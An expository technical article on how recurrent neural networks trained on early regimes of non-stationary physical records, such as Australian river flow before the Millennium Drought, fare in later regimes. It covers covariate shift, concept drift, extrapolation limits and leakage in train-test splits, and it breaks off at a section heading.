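# How recurrent networks trained on early operating regimes generalise to later regimes in non-stationary physical time series

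## Recurrent networks and changing physical processes

A recurrent neural network is a statistical model that processes a sequence of measurements one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Hydrologists use them to compute river flow from weather, and engineers use them to predict the behaviour of gas turbines and fusion devices. A modeller fits the network to one part of a record and then runs it on another part, which in practical forecasting always comes later.

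Rivers in south-eastern Australia passed through comparatively wet decades after 1950 and then entered the Millennium Drought, which lasted from about 1997 to 2010. Clark, Lerat and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for monthly rainfall–runoff modelling*, fitted a separate network to each of 496 Australian catchments (the land that drains to one river gauge) on the months up to December 1995, and ran it on the months from January 1996. High flows made up about 5.5% of the observations in the earlier period and 3.1% in the later one. Each network therefore had to predict drought flows using a relation between weather and river flow learned mostly from wetter months.

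A regime is a period in which a process behaves in one characteristic way, such as a river's wet years or a turbine's operation at full load. A time series is non-stationary if its statistical properties, or the relation between its inputs and outputs, change over time. For example, a river's mean flow changes as its climate becomes drier.

### The state and the weights

The simplest recurrent network has one internal state, a list of numbers $h_t$ that the network recomputes at every step:

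$$h_t = g(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The vector $x_t$ holds the inputs at step $t$, such as one day's rainfall and temperature. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ are the weights, which training adjusts, and $g$ is usually the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The same weights apply at every step.

This design has a short memory in practice. Training works backwards through the sequence to find how the error depends on each weight, and over many steps this gradient either shrinks to almost nothing or grows without limit. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2018), in *Rainfall–runoff modelling using Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks*, cite a limit of about ten steps. That is ten days in a daily river record, but snow can lie for months before it melts into the river. They trained a simple recurrent network and an LSTM of about the same size on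 one snowy catchment in the Pacific Northwest. The simple network predicted too much river flow in winter and too little in the melt season.

The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, adds a second state, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates that control it. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the logistic function $\sigma$ produces from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate sets how much of each stored value survives the step:

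$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

The input gate sets how much of a candidate update $\tilde{c}_t$ enters the store:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \qquad \tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$

The new cell state is what remains of the old one plus what the input gate admits, with $\odot$ standing for multiplication element by element:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

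Because the old value passes through a multiplication and an addition only, it can last. With a forget gate that stays at 0.99, half of a stored quantity is still there after 69 steps; at 0.9, half has gone within seven. The output gate then sets how much of the cell state shows in the hidden state:

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o), \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

A linear layer turns the hidden state at the last step, $n$, into the prediction:

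$$\hat{y} = W_d h_n + b_d$$

Kratzert and colleagues compare an LSTM's cell states to the stores of a conventional river model (snow, soil water, groundwater), with gates that regulate how each store drains, fills and releases water. In one trained network, they found a cell whose value began to climb when the temperature dropped below freezing and fell quickly once the nightly minimum rose above it, although the network was trained on weather and river flow without snow measurements. This was a single cell in an arbitrarily chosen catchment, so it illustrates the comparison but does not establish it. The comparison is also limited in a way that matters when conditions change, because a conventional model conserves water by construction, while an LSTM has no such rule and can learn only the regularities in its training data.

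After training, an LSTM's weights are fixed, but each new day of weather still updates its states, $c_t$ and $h_t$, so its stores run down in a drought as they would in any dry spell. However, the rules for how the stores run down and how much flow a given level of storage produces are still those fitted to the training years. Fixed weights also limit the maximum output because every element of the hidden state must stay between −1 and 1, as Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*.

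Two relatives of the LSTM also combine a changing state with fixed weights. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler gated network without a separate cell state. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network whose internal weights are random and never trained. The modeller fits only the output layer, usually by linear regression.

### Windows and standardisation

Recurrent networks usually process a record through a sliding window rather than in one pass. *Use of 1D-CNN for input data size reduction of LSTM* (2021) describes this method for rivers. The network predicts the flow at step $t$ from the weather at steps $t-T+1$ to $t$, then the window moves on by one step and the network runs again. Kratzert and colleagues used 365-day windows in their 2018 study so that each prediction could draw on a full annual cycle, while Clark and colleagues used six months. The states commonly start from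 zero in every window, so earlier conditions cannot affect the prediction. Given identical weather over six dry months, a network with a six-month window receives the same input whether those months fall in a wet decade or at the end of a ten-year drought.

Training on windows also ignores when each window occurred. The 2018 river networks trained on batches of 512 windows from random dates, and each training step reduced the average error over a batch. A window from 1981 therefore counted as much as one from 1994, and their order made no difference. This procedure fits one compromise to all the training years and cannot learn a trend across them unless the inputs reveal it.

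Before the inputs enter the network, modellers standardise them:

$$\tilde{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the variable over the training period. They are also used to scale every later value, because constants computed from the test period would give the model information about the future. Suppose a catchment averaged 80 mm of rain a month in the training years, with a standard deviation of 50 mm. A month with 30 mm then enters the network as −1, one standard deviation below the training mean, even in a decade when 30 mm has become ordinary.

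Targets are also rescaled. Clark and colleagues took the square root of the flow and scaled it so that the training values ran from −1 to 1. A later flood bigger than any in the training years has a target above 1, outside the range the network was trained to produce.

### Measures of error

Most studies report a few standard measures. For observations $y_t$ and predictions $\hat{y}_t$ over $N$ steps, the mean squared error and the mean absolute error are

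$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2, \qquad \mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t |y_t - \hat{y}_t|$$

MSE and MAE are also used as training losses, and the choice between them affects the network's predictions. Squaring makes a few large errors dominate, so a network trained to minimise MSE learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, and floods weigh heavily in its training. A network trained to minimise MAE learns to predict the median.

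Hydrologists mostly use the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE, which divides the squared error by the spread of the observations around their own mean $\bar{y}$:

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect prediction has an NSE of 1. A score of 0 means that the model did no better than a constant forecast equal to the observed mean, and a negative score means that it did worse. The denominator is computed over the test period, so the same error can give different scores in different regimes. An MSE of 4 yields an NSE of 0.8 where the flow has a variance of 20, but 0.5 where a drier period has cut the variance to 8. The mean in the denominator also comes from the test period, so a model that scores 0 in a new regime has matched a baseline that a forecaster at the end of the wet years could not have known.

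### Simulation and forecasting

Researchers in this field use recurrent networks for simulation and forecasting. In simulation, the network receives only the drivers of the process, such as rain and temperature, and computes the response. In forecasting, it receives past values of the series it predicts, with or without the drivers.

Nearing, Klotz and colleagues (2022), in *Data assimilation and autoregression for using near-real-time streamflow observations*, compared LSTMs with and without past flow as an input on 531 catchments in the United States. The simulation network, which did not use past flow, reached a median NSE of 0.796. A network with the same weather inputs plus the previous day's observed flow reached 0.879. Recent flow carries information about the condition of the catchment that the weather inputs lack. When the researchers withheld all past flows during testing, the second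 network performed much like the first. Past values may help in a new regime for the same reason, since yesterday's flow reflects whether a river has begun to run low. However, statistical models that rely on past values often transfer poorly to unfamiliar conditions, and the team did not know whether LSTMs of this type would.

Forecasting also needs a tougher baseline than the mean, such as persistence, which repeats the last observed value. For a stationary series in which neighbouring values have correlation $r$, persistence has an NSE of about $2r-1$, so it scores about 0.90 on a slow river with $r = 0.95$. A network that scores 0.88 on that river is less accurate than persistence, even if its score looks good next to simulation results.

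Forecasting several steps ahead adds a further difficulty because the observations run out. In a closed-loop forecast, the network's own predictions become its next inputs, so an error at one step affects all later steps. Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, describe the usual routine, in which the network is trained on observed inputs, warmed up on one window of real data, and then run on its own output.

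### One fixed mapping and the changes it meets

Each of these arrangements has the same form. With a window of $n$ steps and weights $\theta$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}_t = F_\theta(x_{t-n+1}, \ldots, x_t)$$

and $\theta$ carries no time index. (In a forecast, past values of $y$ are among the inputs.) Anyone who uses the network on later data assumes that one mapping from inputs to outputs, learned early, holds for the whole record. For some systems that is reasonable. Magri and colleagues restrict their treatment to systems whose long-run statistics never change and whose path keeps returning to the neighbourhood of states that it has visited before, and from this they conclude that every part of a record is equally informative, wherever it falls in time. A river entering a drought, or a machine that wears, gives no such guarantee.

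Statisticians use two probability distributions to describe how the assumption can fail: $P(X)$, the distribution of the inputs, and $P(Y \mid X)$, the distribution of the output for given inputs.

Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, less rain falls, but the hillsides still turn any given sequence of weather into the same flow. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes this as a change in the causes of the inputs that leaves the mechanism from input to output unchanged. The true mapping still holds, but the early data may not have determined it in the region where the new inputs fall. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) includes sensor replacement and recalibration as examples of covariate shift, but these can also change $P(Y \mid X)$. If a new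 rain gauge reads 10% high, a recorded 55 mm now stands for 50 mm of real rain, so it corresponds to a different flow than before. The physics is the same, but the relation between the recorded values has changed, and the network receives only those values.

Under concept drift, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes, and the Millennium Drought is again an example. *The influence of multiyear drought on the annual rainfall-runoff relationship* tested annual records from south-eastern Australia and found that the long drought had significantly shifted the relation between rainfall and runoff. Fowler, Peel and colleagues (2022) examine the causes in *Explaining changes in rainfall–runoff relationships during and after Australia's Millennium Drought*. Fowler, quoted in the magazine Cosmos, describes such shifts as "a tendency for less annual streamflow for a given annual precipitation". A mapping that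 was exactly right for the wet decades would then overestimate streamflow in the dry ones.

Authors define "concept drift" differently. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) notes that an influential 2014 survey used the term for both kinds of change, calling a change in the inputs alone "virtual" and a change in the relation "real". Here the term means only a change in the relation. Formal definitions often assume that only one distribution changes at a time, but rainfall and runoff per unit of rain both fell during the Australian drought.

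The noise can also change. Noise is heteroscedastic if its variance differs between outputs, inputs or periods. For example, if a river gauge's error is a fixed percentage of the flow, its readings scatter more in absolute terms in wet years than in dry ones, even though the average response to rain is the same. Strictly, this is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, which includes the spread of the output. It deserves separate treatment because the best prediction of the mean stays the same, while the smallest error that any model can reach changes, and with it the share of the training loss that each period or output contributes.

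The pace of a change matters as well as its kind. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, which happens within a single time step, from incremental drift, which adds a slight change at every step, and from recurrent drift, in which an earlier state returns, as the seasons do. Seasonal changes seldom cause problems for a network trained on a long enough record, because fifteen years of data include fifteen winters. But the training years may include nothing like a decade-long drought, and a slow trend keeps moving the process further from the conditions in those years.

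## Why a mapping fitted to early data can be wrong later

A simple formula exists for a linear predictor's error in the later period, but not for a recurrent network's. The formula separates the error that any linear fit would make in that period from the error caused by fitting to the earlier one.

Let the prediction be $w^\top x$, where $x$ is a vector of inputs that includes a constant 1 (so that the fit has an intercept) and $w$ is a vector of weights. Write $\mathbb{E}_1$ for an average over early conditions and $\mathbb{E}_2$ for an average over late ones. The weights with the smallest mean squared error in each period are

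$$w_k = \Sigma_k^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_k[x y], \qquad \Sigma_k = \mathbb{E}_k[x x^\top], \qquad k = 1, 2$$

The matrix $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of the inputs, here without subtracting their means. For any weights $w$, the late error expands to

$$\mathbb{E}_2[(y - w^\top x)^2] = \mathbb{E}_2[(y - w_2^\top x)^2] + 2(w_2 - w)^\top \mathbb{E}_2[x\,(y - w_2^\top x)] + (w - w_2)^\top \Sigma_2\, (w - w_2)$$

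The middle term is zero. If the errors of $w_2$ still varied with one of the inputs, a change in that input's weight would reduce them, and $w_2$ would not be the best late fit. Setting $w = w_1$ gives the excess error of the early fit:

$$\text{excess late error} = (w_1 - w_2)^\top \Sigma_2\, (w_1 - w_2)$$

This error is the squared gap between the early and late best fits, weighted by the late input covariance. If a river's later record contains almost no snow, a badly wrong coefficient on snowfall adds almost nothing to the error, while a slightly wrong coefficient on an input that has become large and variable can add a lot.

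A real fit uses a finite record, so its weights also scatter around $w_1$. More early data reduces that scatter but does not change the gap between $w_1$ and $w_2$.

### Changed inputs, unchanged law

Suppose only the inputs change and the true relation is linear, $y = w_*^\top x$ plus noise. Then $\mathbb{E}_k[xy] = \Sigma_k w_*$, so $w_1 = w_2 = w_*$ and the excess is zero, whatever the late inputs are. This requires the early inputs to vary in every direction. Otherwise $\Sigma_1$ has no inverse and the early data don't determine all the weights.

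The result also holds for nonlinear models. In *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) proves it for any model that predicts a probability distribution for $y$. The true parameters give the lowest expected loss at each value of $x$, so they also give the lowest average loss over any distribution of $x$. Tian credits the original analysis to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Much of the later theory starts from the same favourable case. For example, *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) assumes that one set of weights is best in both periods.

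Limited early data still adds to the late error. With $n$ independent early observations and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, scatter in the fitted weights adds about $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1^{-1}\Sigma_2)/n$, where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a straight line fitted on $x$ from 0 to 1 and used on $x$ from 1 to 2, this is $14\sigma^2/n$, against $2\sigma^2/n$ on the early range. For a quadratic it is $255\sigma^2/n$, against $3\sigma^2/n$. This error vanishes as $n$ grows, but the more flexible model needs far more early data to keep it equally small on the later range.

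For general models the condition is stricter. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a finite set of $|\mathcal{F}|$ candidate functions that includes the true one, and bounds the late error of its estimator, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by a constant times

$$C_\infty\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $C_\infty$ is the largest ratio between the late and the early density of any input. A ratio of ten makes the guarantee ten times weaker. If a later input never occurred before, $C_\infty$ is infinite and there is no guarantee. A straight line can still extrapolate because its two weights, determined on one interval, fix it everywhere, whereas data from one interval don't determine a neural network's outputs outside it.

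A fitted mapping can also be wrong later because the model cannot represent the true relation. For example, suppose $y = x^2$ holds without noise in both periods, and $x$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 early and from 1 to 2 late. The least-squares line fitted to the early data has slope 1 and intercept $-1/6$.

| | $x$ from 0 to 1 | $x$ from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best line for this range | $x - 1/6$ | $3x - 13/6$ |
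| MSE of that line | 1/180 | 1/180 |
| MSE of the early line | 1/180 | 241/180 ≈ 1.34 |
| NSE of the early line | 0.94 | −0.77 |

The formula reproduces the loss. The two lines differ by $2 - 2x$, and the average of $(2-2x)^2$ over the late range is 4/3, which equals 241/180 minus 1/180. Testing the line on held-out points between 0 and 1 would have given an NSE of 0.94 and shown no sign of a problem. The mean squared error still grew 241-fold in the late range, although the process itself had not changed.

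A misspecified model fitted to early data can be wrong later because its best fit depends on where the inputs fall. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains this for linear approximations to a curve. Shimodaira's remedy was to weight each early observation by the ratio of late to early density. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) uses the same pair, a quadratic true function and a linear model, to explain when this weighting matters. Weighting would not help in the example, because the early record contains no points beyond 1 to weight more heavily.

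### What a flexible network does beyond its data

A model more flexible than a straight line can also be wrong outside the range of the early data. A neural network with enough units can match $x^2$ closely between 0 and 1, but the data constrain it only on that interval. Infinitely many functions agree with $x^2$ there and differ beyond it, and the network's architecture and training procedure determine which one it learns.

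For one family of networks, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove where that choice leads. They take a feedforward network (one without a recurrent state) with a single input and output, whose units apply either the hyperbolic tangent or the logistic function. If the training inputs end at $b$, there are constants $C$, $\kappa$ and $f_\infty$ such that

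$$|f(x) - f_\infty| \le C e^{-\kappa (x - b)} \quad \text{as } x \to \infty$$

The proof goes layer by layer. Each unit in the first layer computes $\tanh(wx + b')$, which approaches 1 or −1 exponentially fast as $x$ grows. The second layer then receives almost constant inputs, so its outputs settle too, and the same happens in every later layer. A network of this kind that fits $x^2$ perfectly on the early range must therefore level off eventually, while $x^2$ keeps growing, reaching 4 at $x = 2$ and 100 at $x = 10$.

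How soon the network's output levels off depends on the weights, which determine $C$ and $\kappa$. For example, $\tanh(0.1x)$ is still within 3% of a straight line at $x = 3$ and does not become nearly flat until about $x = 30$. The theorem rules out correct extrapolation of a growing law to arbitrary distances, but the network may still give sensible predictions in a later regime slightly outside the training range.

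The paper's broader claim, that networks extrapolate badly because their building blocks lack structural variety, has weaker support. According to its first proposition, if all the functions in a class satisfy one common differential equation, there is a smooth function that fits the data as closely as desired yet lies arbitrarily far from every member of the class. The proof treats linear equations with constant coefficients. Networks of hyperbolic tangents with adjustable weights satisfy no common equation of that kind, so the proposition, as proved, does not apply to them.

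In small experiments, Dakhmouche and Gorji compared a standard three-layer network, 16 units wide, with a combination of subnetworks of different depths. The combination cut the extrapolation MSE from 1.17 to 0.08 on a sine wave but only from 0.22 to 0.15 on a quadratic, and the standard network did better on a hyperbolic tangent. On electricity data, the combination's advantage was about 23% in the shortest extrapolation window and about 1% in the longest.

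Networks built from rectified linear units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) do not flatten, but *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that two-layer networks of this type approach straight lines away from the training data. Its experiments suggest that they often do so close to the edge of that data. They can therefore extrapolate a linear law but not a quadratic one, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports the same failure for polynomials of any degree above one.

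Neither result covers recurrent networks directly. A recurrent network receives a new input and updates its state at every step, so the effect of an extreme input depends on the inputs before it. However, the hyperbolic tangent and logistic functions inside an LSTM saturate in the same way.

### A driver that nobody measured

A mapping can also fail when the relationship between inputs and outputs changes, even if the distribution of inputs does not. Suppose $y = a x$, where $x$ is always spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $a$, which no instrument records, doubles from 1 to 2 at some point. The early fit, $\hat{y} = x$, is perfect. After the change, its MSE is the average of $(2x - x)^2$, or 1/3. This equals the variance of the late observations, so the NSE falls from 1 to 0. Monitoring only the inputs would not detect the change.

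A function of $x$ alone cannot fit both periods, however much data it is trained on, because the true output at a given $x$ is $x$ in one period and $2x$ in the other. If half the training record comes from each period, the best such function is $1.5x$, which has an MSE of 1/12 in both.

Many physical quantities can play the role of $a$. Fowler and colleagues describe less river flow for the same annual rainfall during the Australian drought, which resembles a fall in $a$. In engineering, *On the adaptation of recurrent neural networks for system identification* (2022) considers a machine whose dynamics change, through ageing or different external conditions, until the network fitted to its original state is no longer accurate enough. In forecasting, the symptom is that similar histories lead to different futures. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) show an example in *On the Role of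 Reversible Instance Normalization*, where one electricity customer's consumption follows different courses after similar past windows.

Memory can solve the problem if it holds the right information. A network that also receives the previous pair, $x_{t-1}$ and $y_{t-1}$, could compute

$$\hat{y}_t = x_t \cdot \frac{y_{t-1}}{x_{t-1}}$$

This rule makes one wrong prediction when $a$ doubles and is exact from the next step on, with no change to its weights. A recurrent network can in principle behave this way. *Adaptive classification of temporal signals in fixed-weights recurrent neural networks* (2007) proves that fixed weights suffice to recognise functions of time that contain an unknown parameter. This existence proof does not guarantee that training on a particular record will find such weights.

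Whether training finds them depends on whether $a$ varied in the training record. With a constant $a = 1$ and no noise, both $\hat{y}_t = x_t$ and the ratio rule have zero training error, so the data cannot distinguish them. Noise makes matters worse. Suppose each observation carries noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that across the training regimes $a$ follows a normal distribution with mean $a_0$ and variance $\tau^2$. The estimate of $a$ from recent pairs that minimises the expected squared error is

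$$\hat{a} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i + \lambda a_0}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

The less $a$ varied in training, the larger $\lambda$ becomes and the less the recent pairs count. Suppose $a$ doubles from $a_0 = 1$ to 2, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and ten recent pairs whose squared inputs sum to 3.3. A network that had learned this formula in training regimes with $\tau = 0.5$ would estimate $a$ as 1.99 on average, compared with 1.77 for $\tau = 0.1$ and 1.12 for $\tau = 0.02$. If $a$ never varied in training, the estimate stays at 1, because using the recent pairs would only have added their noise to the predictions, so the network learns to ignore the pairs it would later need to detect the change.

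Researchers have examined this choice in networks that predict from example pairs, though mostly not recurrent ones. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) trained feedforward networks and transformers (networks that weigh all elements of a sequence against one another) on many linear relations, each with its own coefficients. With enough computation, the networks came close to the lowest achievable error, which a formula like the one above attains. But when the training set contained only a limited number of relations, a network could beat that formula on them by storing their coefficients in its weights. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) calls these the generalising and memorising solutions, and defines the memorising one as whatever minimises error on the training distribution. A river record with a single regime corresponds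 to a training set with a single relation.

*Modeling unknown dynamical systems with hidden parameters* (2022) reports a more encouraging result on simulated systems. It trained a network on trajectories of an enzyme-reaction model, using a memory of 50 past steps and withholding the model's twelve parameters. The network could then predict trajectories for parameter values it had to infer from the past states. Every parameter stayed within 10% of its nominal value, so the result supports the idea that a network can infer parameters within a known range of variation, but it is little evidence of how a network would perform if a parameter doubled.

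The contents of the memory matter as much as its length. A river simulation network can follow a hidden change only if the change can be inferred from the weather in its window, and six months of rainfall data is not enough if $a$ depends on groundwater that took five years to build up. If $a$ changes because someone builds a dam, rainfall may not reflect the change, and fuel flow may not reflect the erosion of a turbine blade, in which case the network needs the system's recent outputs or a measurement of the changed quantity.

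Many nonlinear systems have several basins of attraction, which are sets of starting states that lead to different long-run behaviour. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) proves that data from one basin cannot in general determine the behaviour in another. The proof uses infinitely many systems that match the true one where the data lie but go to a different resting point elsewhere. A recurrent network's memory alone cannot tell these systems apart, because they all produce the same histories within the first basin.

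### Linear recurrent networks trained on transients

The gap formula carries over to a recurrent setting almost unchanged. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Transients*, study a process that starts in an atypical state and then settles. Its hidden state $z$ has $d$ components and follows

$$z_{p+1} = A_* z_p + \xi_{p+1}$$

where $A_*$ is a fixed matrix that shrinks every state and $\xi$ is random noise. The learner observes only $u = Sz$, a random mixture with $M$ components, far fewer than $d$, and predicts the next $u$ as $Bu$. It trains on $N$ separate runs of $P$ steps, each starting from its own random state. The test takes place after the process has settled into its stationary distribution.

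Let $H$ be the average covariance of $z$ over the training steps and $\Sigma_\infty$ its covariance in the stationary state. The best matrix for each is an ordinary regression:

$$B_1 = S A_* H S^\top (S H S^\top)^{-1}, \qquad B_2 = S A_* \Sigma_\infty S^\top (S \Sigma_\infty S^\top)^{-1}$$

Chen and colleagues split the test error exactly into the unavoidable noise, an approximation error (what the best $B$ still misses because it sees too little of the state), a shift term, errors from unfinished optimisation and from finite samples, and two interaction terms that can be negative. The shift term is

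$$\text{Shift} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[(B_1 - B_2)\, S\Sigma_\infty S^\top (B_1 - B_2)^\top\right]$$

which is again the squared gap between the two best fits, weighted by the later input covariance. They also derive

$$B_1 - B_2 = (S A_* - B_2 S)\,(H - \Sigma_\infty)\, S^\top (S H S^\top)^{-1}$$

The shift is therefore zero if $H = \Sigma_\infty$, which happens when the runs begin in the stationary distribution. It is also zero if $S A_* = B_2 S$, that is, if the learner's matrix reproduces the true dynamics exactly, as it would if the learner saw the whole state. As in the earlier result about covariate shift, harm in the recurrent case requires both a change in the inputs and a model that cannot represent the law.

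The transient has less effect on the average variance in longer runs. Consider one component of $z$ that keeps 90% of its value at each step and starts with four times its stationary variance. Its average variance is 2.4 times the stationary value over ten steps and 1.16 times over a hundred. The theorem bounds the shift by a constant times the approximation error. If the variances of the initial states fall off across components at least as fast as those of the noise, it bounds the shift by that error divided by $P^2$.

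Training on early states that differ from those in the test period can help, provided that the same law governs both periods. Strong initial states excite components that are barely visible in the stationary state, so the network learns them faster. In a simulation with unusually strong initial variation, Chen and colleagues found that the total error rose as they divided a fixed total of about 262,000 training steps into fewer, longer runs.

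The main limit of the work is that $A_*$ never changes, so the theory covers only covariate shift. The process also moves towards a settled state, whereas a warming catchment or a wearing machine moves away from one. The model has no gates and no nonlinearity. The constants in the bounds are fixed for a given speed of settling, and the bounds do not extend uniformly to processes that settle ever more slowly. This matters for a river fed by groundwater with a memory of many years.

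### A trained LSTM as a feedback system

Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, start instead from an LSTM after training and ask how far a disturbance of its inputs can push its output. They collect the cell and hidden states into one vector $s_t$, record its path as the network runs on data, and fit a linear approximation by least squares:

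$$s_t \approx A s_{t-1} + B x_t$$

A regime change enters as an added disturbance, so that the network receives $x_t + d_t$. If both versions start from the same state, the deviation between them follows $\delta_t = A\delta_{t-1} + B d_t$. Control engineers measure the worst-case amplification of such a system by its $H_\infty$ norm, the largest factor by which it can magnify an input of any frequency. Let $\Gamma$ be this norm for the path from the disturbance to the last layer's hidden state, and let $\alpha$ bound the total size of the disturbance, $\sqrt{\sum_t \|d_t\|^2} \le \alpha$. Then no hidden state moves by more than $\Gamma\alpha$, and the expected loss changes by at most

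$$L\left(\beta + G\sqrt{\tau + 1}\;\Gamma\alpha\right)$$

$L$ and $G$ limit how steeply the loss and the output layer can change with their inputs, $\tau + 1$ is the number of hidden states that the output layer takes as input, and $\beta$ bounds the change in the true output. For squared error, which has no such limit, the paper derives a similar bound with an added quadratic term.

The theorem is restrictive because it requires the disturbance to be independent of the inputs, the linear system to be stable, and someone to supply $\beta$ from knowledge of the process. Under concept drift, $\beta$ represents how much the river's response has changed, which is the unknown we need to determine. The theorem also describes only a linear approximation of the network. A strong shift can saturate the network's gates, and an approximation fitted to ordinary data may then fail.

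Long memory, the reason for using an LSTM, can also make a lasting offset much more damaging. In a system with one state, $\Gamma = |B|/(1 - |A|)$, so with $B = 0.1$, raising $A$ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises $\Gamma$ from 1 to 10. The value of $\alpha$ grows with the square root of the offset's duration, so an offset of one standard deviation that lasts 100 steps gives $\alpha = 10$. The bound can therefore easily exceed the largest possible change in any element of the hidden state, which is 2 because each element lies between −1 and 1.

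Termehchi and colleagues tested the bound on a year of hourly electricity use in a Californian building. They trained a two-layer LSTM on the first 70% of the year to predict 24 hours from the previous 96, and added artificial disturbances to the last 10%. The loss never exceeded the bound, which was tightest when every disturbance had the same magnitude and a random sign. As the maximum disturbance rose from 0.08 to 2.55 kW, the increase in root-mean-square error grew from about 0.05 to 2.7 kW. A competing bound stopped working at about 0.35 kW.

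These tests are not much like a change of regime. Changes with random signs largely cancel over a day, whereas a drought lowers the rainfall input in the same direction for years. To separate covariate shift from concept drift, the team compared the correlation between inputs and outputs before and after the disturbance, and took a nearly unchanged correlation as a sign that the relation had not changed. In the example $y = ax$, the correlation is 1 both before and after $a$ doubles, so this test would misclassify the doubled response as covariate shift.

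## What a split in time shows and what it hides

Modellers cannot compute in advance the gap between the best fit to the early regime and the best fit to the later one, because it depends on future data. They estimate it by withholding part of the record, fitting the network to the rest and scoring it on the withheld part. The score can range from nearly perfect to worse than that of a constant prediction, depending on which part they withhold.

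### Five ways to divide a record

For example, a network might compute each day's river flow from the weather of that day and the three days before it. A 20-day record then contains 17 four-day windows, the first ending on day 4 and the last on day 20.

In a random split of rows, the modeller assigns single days to the training or test set before building windows. If the training set receives days 1, 2, 5 and 9, the first window joins them as if they were consecutive. Many splitting routines also shuffle the rows, so a window may hold days 17, 3, 11 and 8 in that order, without the wet and dry spells whose effect the network has to learn.

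A random split of windows avoids this. The modeller builds all 17 windows first and then assigns whole windows at random, so the days inside each one stay in order.

In a chronological split, the training windows might end on days 4 to 15 and the test windows on days 16 to 20. The window that ends on day 16 still contains the weather of days 13 to 15, which is also in the training data. This is legitimate because a forecaster on day 16 would have those measurements too, and no flow from the test period enters the training. *LagNet* (2026), a paper on long-range forecasting, describes the usual form of this protocol for public benchmarks. The inputs for each test block include the last observations of the block before it, but the values to predict all fall within the test block. A validation block between training and test is used to choose which version of the network to test. The protocol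 shuffles only the training windows.

Rolling-origin testing repeats the chronological split at several dates. For example, the modeller trains on days 1 to 8 and tests on days 9 to 12, then trains on days 1 to 12 and tests on days 13 to 16. In general, with cut dates $t_1 < t_2 < \dots$, the modeller trains on every $t \le t_i$ in round $i$ and tests on $t_i < t \le t_{i+1}$.

In 1986 the hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed the differential split-sample test, which divides a record by its conditions. If a model will have to work in a drier climate, the modeller calibrates it on the wet years and tests it on the dry ones, and does the reverse for a wetter climate.

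| Split | Nearest training target to a test target | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | Usually one step away | Very little for a recurrent network, because the sequences are scrambled |
| Random windows | Usually one step away | Filling gaps in a record |
| Chronological | One step away at the boundary, then further and further | Use in the period that followed |
| Rolling origin | The same, at several dates | Use in several periods that followed |
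| Differential | Depends on where the dry years lie | Use under conditions unlike the training years |

### Why neighbouring windows leak

Suppose that each window is four days long and a random split puts the one covering days 7 to 10 into the test set. The windows ending on days 9 and 11 each share three of its four days. If either is in the training set, the network has trained on an almost identical input, paired with the flow of an adjacent day. In an 80:20 split, the chance that neither neighbour is in the training set is about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so about 96% of the test windows have a near-copy in training. With 365-day windows, the near-copies share 364 days.

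A network can profit from this without learning any hydrology. Suppose that it recalls the flows of the day before and the day after from training, and combines them. For a simple series in which each value depends on the past only through the previous value, with correlation $r$ between neighbours, the best combination leaves an error of

$$\frac{1 - r^2}{1 + r^2}$$

times the variance of the series. At $r = 0.95$ this gives an NSE of 0.95. The best possible forecast from the previous day alone reaches only $r^2$, or 0.90, because a real forecaster does not have tomorrow's flow. The leaked score is therefore higher than any honest one-day forecast of that series could be. Faster sampling makes the problem worse. If the same river supplied hourly readings, the NSE from recalling both neighbours would be about 0.998.

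### Fuel flow on an icebreaker

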